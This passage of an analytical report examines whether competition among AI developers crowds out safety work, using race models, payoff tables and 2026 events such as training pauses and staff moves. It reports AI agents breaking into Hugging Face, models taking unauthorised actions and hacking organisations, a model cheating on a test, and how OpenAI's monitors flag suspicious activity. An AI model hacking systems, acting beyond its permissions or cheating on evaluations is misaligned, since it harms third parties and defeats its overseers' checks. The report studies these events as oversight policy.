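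The two-developer example shows how this can happen if we extend it to n developers who share the $10 billion market equally and all cut their tests. Each makes $10 billion divided by n and expects to lose n × $1 billion to accidents. With three developers, each still comes out about $0.3 billion ahead. With four, each loses $1.5 billion. But each of the four would lose more by quitting, because it would give up $2.5 billion in profit and still expect to lose $3 billion from the other three's accidents, so it stays.

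More money always speeds firms up, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, it can make the outcome safer because firms put some of the extra money into safety, while above that number it makes the outcome more dangerous. A rich developer's safety budget could therefore grow for years under competition, but if a new rival pushed the number of firms past the critical number, the same wealth could increase the risk.

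Economists don't agree that more competitors make things worse. Polborn, who co-wrote the model above, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the least careful one determines the risk for everybody. A single developer would be fairly careful and two are the worst case, at least when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Each competitor after the second makes it less likely that slightly relaxing the restrictions changes who wins. With n developers, the incentive to relax them is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

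Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees with the later paper. In his main calibration, labs put 11% of their computing into capability research when two compete, 50% when three compete and 95%, the most the model allows, when four compete. These figures are illustrative, because Gan took the 18-month timetable and the 75% chance of catastrophe from another group's scenario and set the strength of the competition so that three labs would choose 50%. When each additional lab adds a fixed hazard of its own, the share of computing put into research can fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

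In all these models, a developer with no rival has less reason to hurry than one of two close competitors. The effect of a fourth or fifth competitor differs between models, so the number of companies is a poor measure of competitive pressure. The size of the leader's advantage and the profit from being first are better measures.

There is also a counterargument to the warning about public information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster. They race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pausing are both stable outcomes, so each firm's behaviour depends on what it expects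 the other to do.

In this model, secrecy makes it harder for firms to hold back. A firm that can hide its progress until launch can build a larger lead before the other responds, so it gains more by breaking an understanding between them. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model choose only once and can't punish each other. Frontier developers release models every few months and follow each other's progress closely, which makes the later model more realistic on this point. Outside testers who publish what a developer's internal models can do could therefore help rivals hold back, but they might make a close race more frantic if no understanding exists.

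### Why outside testing is especially exposed

Economists call something a public good when people who did not pay for it can use it too. Polborn applies the idea to restraint, which lowers the risk for every competitor but makes the one showing restraint less likely to win. Much of what outside testers produce is also a public good. Every developer can use METR's methods for measuring agents, and when a weakness in one model is published, the makers of similar models learn that theirs may share it. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's study to avoid helping competitors.

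External testing burdens the company being tested. It may launch later, its staff spend time answering questions, and it may look worse than rivals that allow no outside testing. For example, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating came out on the day OpenAI's first customers got the model, while developers that hadn't given METR access had no such report to explain.

Suppose an outside test would find a flaw that the models of five developers share. Fixing the flaw is worth $40 million to each developer, or $200 million in all, and the delay from testing costs the tested developer $100 million. Together, the five would gain $100 million if one of them took the test. But that developer would lose $60 million, so each waits for another to go first.

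*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a similar incentive to wait, but for product launches instead of tests. Two firms choose between launching now and running more private trials. If their technologies are similar, each firm can learn from the other's launch whether its own technology is safe. When private trials are imprecise, both may hold back, hoping to learn from the other's accident. When trials are precise or launching first brings a large advantage, both may launch too early. Free-riding can therefore have the useful effect of delaying a launch, but it has no such benefit for outside testing, because if every firm waits, none gets tested.

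A developer that runs its own tests can keep the results private, fix problems quietly and stop testing when it wants to launch. Customers and governments have more reason to believe outside tests, but how much this helps the developer depends on whether they ask for outside testing.

### When competition does not reduce safety

Some safety work also makes a better product. Companies won't give an agent access to their accounts or code if it deletes files or ignores instructions, so developers have commercial reasons to prevent such failures. They have less commercial reason to address the dangers that concern METR and Apollo Research most. For example, a customer who uses a model to finish a spreadsheet has little reason to care whether it could hide its intentions from its developer.

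Safety research doesn't have to slow down capability research, either. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that developers can instead divert computing power from serving customers to safety research. In Gan's scenario, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability, but customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during that period. However, a company competing for those customers may dislike this as much as a delay, and tests just before a launch still take time.

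Being first may be worth less than developers think. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulation to become clearer. Askell and colleagues cite arguments from other studies that these advantages often outweigh those of arriving first, and they present their own analysis as a pessimistic case. But Choi and colleagues list reasons why an early lead in AI might grow: user data improves the model, personalised agents make switching harder, and a better model helps its developer build the next one. In the worked example, if launching first moved only $0.5 billion in sales instead of $2 billion, A would make $4.5 billion if it alone cut its tests short and $5 billion if it finished them, so both developers would finish their tests without any rule.

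Customers and insurers can demand safety only if they can recognise it. As Askell and colleagues note, buyers can't judge a complex model's safety themselves, and waiting for accidents is a dangerous way to find out. Outside testing can give buyers the information they lack, so it can counteract the competitive pressure to cut spending on testing. An insurer could refuse to cover an untested model or charge more for it. This would help more with ordinary losses than with a catastrophe, which could cost more than any insurer can pay.

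#### Liability

Liability makes developers pay for some of the harm they cause. Suppose a court requires a developer to pay for the $30 billion in harm to the public whenever its model causes the accident. Cutting tests would then cost A another $3 billion on average.

| | A finishes its tests | A cuts, no liability | A cuts, full liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B finishes its tests | $5 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
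| B cuts its tests | $2 billion | $3 billion | $0 |

A now makes $2 billion more by finishing, whatever B does. The court doesn't have to recover all of the public's losses, because finishing is more profitable once A expects to pay more than a third of them, or over $10 billion per accident. But a company can't pay more than it has. If A would go bankrupt after paying $8 billion, cutting adds only $0.8 billion to its costs on average, so A makes $5.2 billion by cutting and $5 billion by finishing. Liability therefore works worst for the largest accidents, and it doesn't work at all if the accident leaves no working courts.

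Too much liability can also stop launches that would benefit society. A developer that had to bear all the harm would be too cautious, because it doesn't capture all the value its customers get. Choi and colleagues calculate that if customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the incentives of a firm with no rivals match society's when it bears a third of the harm. With a rival, even well-designed liability may not be enough, because each firm still wants to launch before the other.

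#### A shared accident

An accident at one company can hurt all of them. Several companies that had nothing to do with the Hugging Face breach signed the White House accord that followed it. In the worked example, a shared loss of $10 billion is too small to stop A from cutting its testing. If an accident cost each developer more than $20 billion, cutting would cost A more than the $2 billion it gains, and both developers would finish their tests in their own interest. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that a high enough risk rules out racing. This only works if developers believe in the risk, and the least worried of them may not.

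#### Binding rules and voluntary restraint

A rule that made both developers finish their tests would raise each one's profit from $3 billion to $5 billion. A promise would not be enough, because each could gain $1 billion by breaking it. A fine of more than $1 billion would remove that gain if it were certain to be imposed. If the regulator caught only half the violations, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, so a regulator that catches more violations can rely on smaller fines.

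Competitive pressure is one reason companies might sincerely ask for regulation. UChicago Harris quotes Ethan Bueno de Mesquita making this point about AI executives who warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. A rule that binds all developers lets each one slow down without falling behind the others. Asking for regulation doesn't prove good faith, though, since a company can also ask for rules that burden its smaller competitors more.

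One developer acting alone achieves less. If only A finishes its tests, its profit falls from $3 billion to $2 billion and the public's expected harm halves. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect that when one company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals will slow down too. The worked example doesn't allow for this, because B can only finish its tests or cut them. In Gan's racing model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. At his main settings, they ignore a small slowdown and only partly match a large one.

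The effect of a safety rule also depends on what it covers. The White House accord provides for audits of safety controls but sets no limit on speed, and Gan argues that audits alone would not slow the race. In his model, when every lab must put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%. The model exaggerates the labs' response because it doesn't count customers' payments, so the labs leave no computing for customers. But a real developer could also respond to a safety requirement partly by speeding up capability research.

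Developers that compete repeatedly may keep up their safety testing without a regulator. Suppose developer A gains $1 billion by cutting its tests on one launch, but loses $2 billion on each later launch if developer B responds by cutting its own tests. One later launch is enough to deter A, provided A values a dollar of next year's profit at more than 50 cents today. B has to notice that A has cut its tests, which is difficult when the tests happen inside A's offices. An independent tester with good access could tell B.

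Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour such cooperation: companies trust each other, they gain a lot if all of them are careful, they lose little if others cheat, they gain little by cheating themselves, and the damage is large if all of them cut safety. Pharmaceutical companies also profit from reaching the market early, they note, but a race to the bottom on safety is not typical of that industry, most plausibly because regulation, lawsuits and customers make failures expensive. The risk for AI therefore depends on how strong those pressures are now. In 2019, Askell and colleagues judged them weaker for AI than for other industries.

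### What the models predict

If the race models are right, a developer will spend a smaller share of its budget on safety and allow less time for testing when a rival draws close. The safety share will rise again when the developer pulls ahead. The leader's behaviour is the most informative, because the 2013 model ties the leader's level of safety directly to the size of its lead. The models also imply that a developer will cut safety more when being first is worth more, for instance before signing large customers who will stay for years.

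Safety's share of spending can also fall without competition, because training runs grow. The timing of the decline helps distinguish the two causes. A decline caused by larger training runs should continue even when the developer is far ahead, while one caused by competition should speed up as the developer's lead shrinks.

Some evidence that people behave like this comes from an experiment rather than from companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

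Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this result was weaker and lost statistical significance when each player's first choice was excluded. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took risks about equally often whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment offers little evidence about risks that harm others. It still suggests that developers who see a competitor take a safety shortcut could do the same.

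Safety work should recover after a serious incident if the incident makes developers expect larger losses from the next one. If only the company responsible spends more, it is probably protecting its reputation or preparing for lawsuits. If its rivals also spend more, a better explanation is that an accident at one company harms them all. After the Hugging Face breach, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Their promises look more like the second pattern, but they concern access, not spending. An improvement that fades within a few launches would suggest that the incident frightened developers without changing what they gain by being first.

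A binding rule should increase safety work at every developer it covers at about the same time, and keep it higher. A voluntary pledge should weaken as soon as competition intensifies, unless developers can see and respond to each other's behaviour. If a capable fifth developer appears and the others' safety shares drop, that would support Gan and the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors over Polborn's earlier model. If safety shares stay level or rise while leads shrink, and there has been no new rule or incident, then either being first is worth less to developers than assumed in the models or something else is keeping them from cutting safety work.

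## What AI companies' own computing and staffing show about crowding out

No frontier developer appears to have reported, for two dates and under the same definition, what share of its computing or staff goes to safety, so outsiders can't check directly whether that share falls when a rival draws close. They have to rely on scattered figures and on the companies' decisions under pressure, which are more informative than the figures. In February 2026, Anthropic gave competitors' progress as a reason for weakening a safety promise. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some training and moved resources to safety while still competing closely with each other.

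Each sense of crowding out requires different data. To tell whether the amount of safety work fell, an analyst would need to know how much computing and staff time a developer gave it each year. To tell whether its share of research and development fell, the analyst would also need the totals for research and development. To tell whether competition drew resources away, the analyst would need more detailed records, such as which computing requests managers refused, where people went when they left safety teams, and how long tests lasted, and would have to compare them with how close the developer's rivals were at the time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track some related measures, partly to show whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety.

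### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", according to Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it.

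Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more computing between budgets. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

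The promise was so vague that even this shortfall is debatable. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the computing in the fourth. On the last reading, a first-year share of 1% to 2% would have been on schedule. But OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year, so even on that reading it kept the promise only if other teams later received the computing.

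Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, safety's share of its computing could have fallen sharply, because the promise covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the following year, and tripled its use every year after that, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of growth in OpenAI's computing costs. The table shows the share of OpenAI's total computing that the team would have received.

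| Year of the promise | OpenAI's total computing | Share if the team gets 5 units a year | Share if the team gets 20 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5% | 20% |
| Second | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Third | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% |

In this example, a fifth of the computing OpenAI used in the fourth year would have been 540 units, 27 times what it promised, even on the most generous reading. Anyone who wants to protect safety's share should therefore ask for a percentage of current computing.

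The Superalignment team is an example of safety work losing resources inside a company, but it's less clear that competition was the cause. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests commercial pressure. But five of Kahn's sources said the computing shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its computing. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

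Altman has given a more personal reason why so many safety researchers left OpenAI. "My vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A ..." he told the New Yorker, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A chief executive with that attitude might have cut traditional safety research even without rivals. OpenAI also arguably had a larger lead in 2023 than it has had since, and the race models predict that a developer well ahead will be more cautious.

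### Shares of computing in 2026

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September, in an analysis of how to measure the pace of AI development. EconoTimes doesn't explain what counted as safety work. The definition matters because monitoring AI agents, protecting a model from theft and testing it before launch could each be counted as safety work or left out.

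Some press reports got the figure wrong. Scripps News, for example, reported that Anthropic dedicated between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. Anthropic estimated that 6% of its research and development (R&D) compute, which excludes the computing that serves customers, went to safety work in general. The 12% was a separate estimate of the share used for R&D driven by AI, so treating it as the safety share would double Anthropic's own estimate.

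Even 6% would be large compared with outside testers' budgets. If half of Anthropic's $40 billion annualised bill for computing and infrastructure went to research and training, 6% of that half would be $1.2 billion a year, about 17 times the $71 million that donors promised METR. The one-half share is a guess, but a developer's internal safety work could plausibly use far more computing than every outside tester combined.

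One week is too short to show a trend or even give a reliable average. Suppose safety work always uses 6 units of computing, while everything else uses 94 units in a week with a large training run and 54 in a week without one. Safety's share is 6% in the first week and 10% in the second, although the amount is the same. The week is still a useful baseline because it came before Anthropic disclosed its own security incidents and announced that it had moved staff. A second estimate using the same method would show whether those moves changed the share.

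OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had moved 5% to 10% of its computing towards safety. This is a change in safety's share, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%. If safety had previously used 3% of OpenAI's computing, for example, it would now use 8% to 13%. A comparison would also require knowing whether OpenAI meant all its computing or only R&D computing, and what it counted as safety.

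In August, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the computing used by the work it covered, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this does not mean OpenAI is spending 20% of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment, although the article's title says that AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to the problem.

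If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its computing, the monitoring system would add 5 units of computing to every 100 and use 4.8% of the new total. Monitoring everything would use 16.7%. The system covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as all use of GPT-6 Astra. Detectors that use little computing check a model's internal activity token by token and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents.

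Monitoring of this kind is harder to crowd out than a research team with a fixed allocation, because its computing grows in proportion to the work it covers, as long as OpenAI keeps the rule. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers, so the monitoring reduces OpenAI's profits or takes computing from something else, possibly other safety work.

### Counts of safety staff

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 opinion piece in Mint, uses AI companies' staff allocation to put the number of people responsible for making AI systems safe at only a few hundred. It argues that the imbalance in staffing casts doubt on the companies' promises.

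A broader definition of safety staff can produce a much larger number. In November 2025, Anthropic had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and the economic effects of AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. If each team had only five members, that would be 300 people at one company. But a count that includes economists studying unemployment measures something different from a count of researchers trying to stop models from deceiving their developers. A developer could double its apparent safety staff just by changing the definition.

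Staff numbers also don't measure experience or influence. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it and told the remaining members that it would move them to other teams. Some may have continued to work on safety, so a company-wide count of safety staff might hardly have changed, even though OpenAI had lost a group with its own leaders and its own claim on computing power.

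People who leave one developer's safety team may do similar work for another. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI safety researchers who left over OpenAI's direction. The industry kept their work even though OpenAI lost it, and it gained a new competitor. One developer's staff figures therefore can't show whether competition reduces safety work overall.

### Decisions made while rivals were close

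OpenAI's reallocation in late 2025 is the clearest case of a company moving resources soon after a rival caught up. Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was improving quickly at writing code. In December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI often refused computing requests from researchers who worked on other things, or gave them too little to test their ideas.

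Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing and investment. Both accounts could be true, since that share could have fallen and still been more than half. But "long-term research" is much broader than safety. The teams that felt neglected included those making image and video models, so the episode is better evidence that competition shifts research budgets than that it reduces safety work.

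Anthropic has sometimes delayed releases for safety tests despite competition. In February 2025, its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. Rivals were preparing launches, and Anthropic was about to close a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordered further tests, which took almost a week and found the model less capable than feared. He described the delay as painful. The episode shows that a developer can put a test ahead of a launch, though a week is short compared with the month or more that a thorough evaluation might take.

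Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without meeting a commitment it had made in 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests for early warning signs, by the time its models reached the third. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had defined the fourth level's capability thresholds, but not the detailed warning-sign tests. The commitment became weaker, but there is no evidence in this episode that a rival caused the change.

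Anthropic explicitly cited competition when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Since 2023, the policy had said that the company would delay AI development that might be dangerous. The new version said it would no longer do so if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Purnell reports in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

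The revised policy promises a delay only if Anthropic's leaders think that the company is ahead and that there is a serious risk of catastrophe. This closely resembles the 2013 race model, since the leader's caution now depends on its lead. If two developers followed this rule and were tied, neither would have to delay, however dangerous their models became. Anthropic also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, but that is a low standard if competitors do little.

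The decision is still weak evidence of a fall in safety spending. Anthropic changed what it might do in a future emergency and didn't announce a cut to its safety budget. It also promised in its new policy to disclose more about how its models perform in safety tests. And competition wasn't the only pressure, because Anthropic was facing threats from the US Department of Defense and said the policy environment had shifted.

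Anthropic's decisions over the following months are mixed evidence on whether competition crowds out safety work. According to The Next Web, by June 2026 the company had withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for the industry to slow down together, and then released the model anyway.

### Pauses and reassignments after the summer incidents

OpenAI made the first large change after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August, it said that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research systems and tried to break into them. It also paused its largest planned training run. Constantin cites two reasons, the breach and strong results from an internal cybersecurity test of Astra on 7 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying, "We temporarily slowed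 the pace of scaling." OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic initially said it saw no need to slow down. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training environments after its models took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It used the pause to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, gave safeguard and security work to researchers who normally train models, and paused new product features.

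Those 150 engineers were about 3% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September. The reassignment moved people off customer products, which is the opposite of crowding out. But customers also pay for reliability, so not all of this work should count as safety work. The teams had to meet security exit criteria, which suggests that at least some of the moves were temporary.

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a finished model probably costs more than briefly pausing training, because the company has already paid to develop the model. OpenAI has since documented a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision did not stop development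 of the Astra line.

In its largest announced delay, on 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders.

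More than 100 people is only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but they may matter more than a typical 2% because they were specialists who could otherwise have worked on capabilities. Not all their work will be alignment research. Much of the programme concerns the theft of models, and Anthropic says it has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Decision | Main reason given |
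|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces two-week pause in some training and puts its largest run on hold | Greater risks from developing and testing more capable models |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Discloses pauses in some training environments and moves about 150 engineers | Time to add monitoring and strengthen test environments |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour |
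| 30 November | Anthropic | Delays pretraining by at least six weeks and moves more than 100 staff | A higher safety standard |

Amodei says a six-week delay is substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a developer were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. The release might be delayed by less than six weeks, though, if Anthropic prepares the training run better or finishes the later stages faster.

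Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei called the resulting delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most capable product lines.

A pause can raise safety's share of computing without adding safety work, because it reduces the computing used for everything else. The reassignments are better evidence that safety work increased, because they added people to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes made short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that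 at other times it hasn't, or has had little choice.

### What caused the changes

The strongest case for blaming OpenAI's priorities comes from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and that it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI reported these incidents, which were cases of lost control rather than 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

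OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and deal with the behaviour. No court has ruled on the claims. Even if Bonta wins, he won't necessarily have shown that competition caused the failures, since a company can put growth first without any rivals.

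The suit could still change what OpenAI expects an accident to cost. Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford, though a court might count violations very differently. The larger threats are two orders that Bonta seeks, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). One would require the company to change how it develops and tests AI, and the other would require it to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

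The timing of the changes fits the race account's claim that if an accident at one developer hurts all of them, its rivals should become more careful too. But the summer of 2026 isn't a clean test of this, because the rivals soon reported incidents of their own. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, and Google reported three on 18 September, according to KTVU. Anthropic may have been responding to its own incidents and not to the damage OpenAI had done to the industry.

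Incidents also did not always lead companies to slow down. In August, after Meta's disclosure, the title of the PYMNTS article contrasted OpenAI slowing down with Meta speeding up. Different expectations about future accidents could explain this. So could Meta's position further behind the leaders, since the race models give a company more reason to take risks when it is behind.

Political pressure is another explanation. OpenAI said its November programme for outside assessors supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Companies that expect new laws may also act early to try to shape them. In his November essay, Amodei presents Anthropic's delay as a first step towards following rules he wants Congress to impose on everyone.

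Employees can apply pressure too. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. A developer that ignores its researchers' concerns risks losing those researchers to a rival, so competition for staff can increase safety work even while competition for customers discourages it.

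Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and argues that it can counteract a race to the bottom, which he considers very real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also says that commercial incentives can make AI's risks worse. Mowshowitz likes the hiring tactic but suspects that some candidates mention safety to show that they will fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much candidates care about it. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build more powerful AI at the same time.

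A company may simply want to look careful. Fortune describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to appear more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale, though he chooses to take it at face value. Marketing for the sale is a less convincing explanation of the November delay, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not punish the delay, though a single day's price can move for many other reasons.

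All of these explanations could be partly right, but we can't tell from them what the companies would have done without rivals. Suppose Anthropic's safety share rose from 6% in July to 8% in December. If it would have reached 15% without competition, competition crowded out safety work even though the share rose. If it would have been only 4% because Anthropic had nobody to outdo, competition increased safety work. Comparing developers doesn't solve this problem, because there are only a few of them and they all compete with one another.

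There is fairly strong evidence that competition influences decisions about safety, mainly because Anthropic cited it when weakening its pledge, but much weaker evidence that it has reduced the amount or share of safety work at any frontier developer. The changes after the summer incidents count against the simple claim that competition always weakens safety. They are compatible with the fuller account of the race, in which developers become more careful when they expect accidents to be more damaging.

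Anthropic's November delay is the hardest change to fit into that account. Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, and no rival had agreed to slow down in return. In February, Kaplan had told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training AI models. The company may now feel secure enough in its lead to give some of it up, or expect others to follow, or value safety more than companies do in the models.

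January will provide a better test, because Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the safety work is not satisfactory by then. If a competitor releases a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic starts pretraining before it has met its own standards, the race account will look much more convincing. If Anthropic extends the delay while falling behind, that decision will be hard to explain with the simplest race models.

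## Who pays outside testers, and how payment affects their independence

In January, Anthropic will judge for itself whether its safety work is good enough to resume pretraining. An outside tester could check that judgement, but someone would have to pay the tester and Anthropic would have to grant access. Refusing developers' money removes one pressure on a tester, but the tester still depends on developers for access, and the fear of losing access can affect a report as much as the fear of losing a fee.

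### Who holds which power

Money for outside testing can come from donors, a government, the developer, or a pool that developers pay into and a third party distributes. The table shows who usually holds the main powers under each arrangement when the work requires private access.

| Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who can end the work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Donors decide whom to fund, and the developer decides whom to admit | The developer by withdrawing access, or donors by not renewing their grants | The tester, within limits it has agreed with the developer |
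| A government | The government, with the developer's consent if testing is voluntary | The government, or the developer if testing is voluntary | The government, within any confidentiality terms |
| The developer | The developer | The developer | Whoever the contract names |
| A pool | The body that runs the pool | That body, and also the developer unless a law guarantees access | The pool's rules |

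For frontier AI, the pool is still largely a proposal.

A little arithmetic shows how payment could affect a report. Suppose a tester is deciding whether to soften a damaging finding. Softening it pays if:

d × V > p × L

Here d is how much a soft report raises the tester's chance of future work with the developer, V is the value of that work, p is the chance that someone exposes the report as soft, and L is the tester's loss if that happens.

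Suppose a commercial tester hopes to win $20 million of future work from a client, and a harsh report would cut its chance of winning that work from 90% to 60%. Softening the report is then worth an expected $6 million (0.3 × $20 million). If getting caught would lose the tester $30 million in business from other clients, softening the report is profitable on average when the chance of getting caught is below 20%.

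A charity that takes no fees can face the same calculation. If donors give it $20 million because it has access to frontier developers, losing that access could cost it as much as losing a contract. Lawrence Chan described this pressure when he said that testers have to stay on developers' good side. The formula assumes testers care only about money, which is unfair to most of them, but it helps show what each payment method changes.

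### Donations

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access and tokens from the companies it assesses. It turns down gifts that employees of frontier developers make or direct, and its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove.

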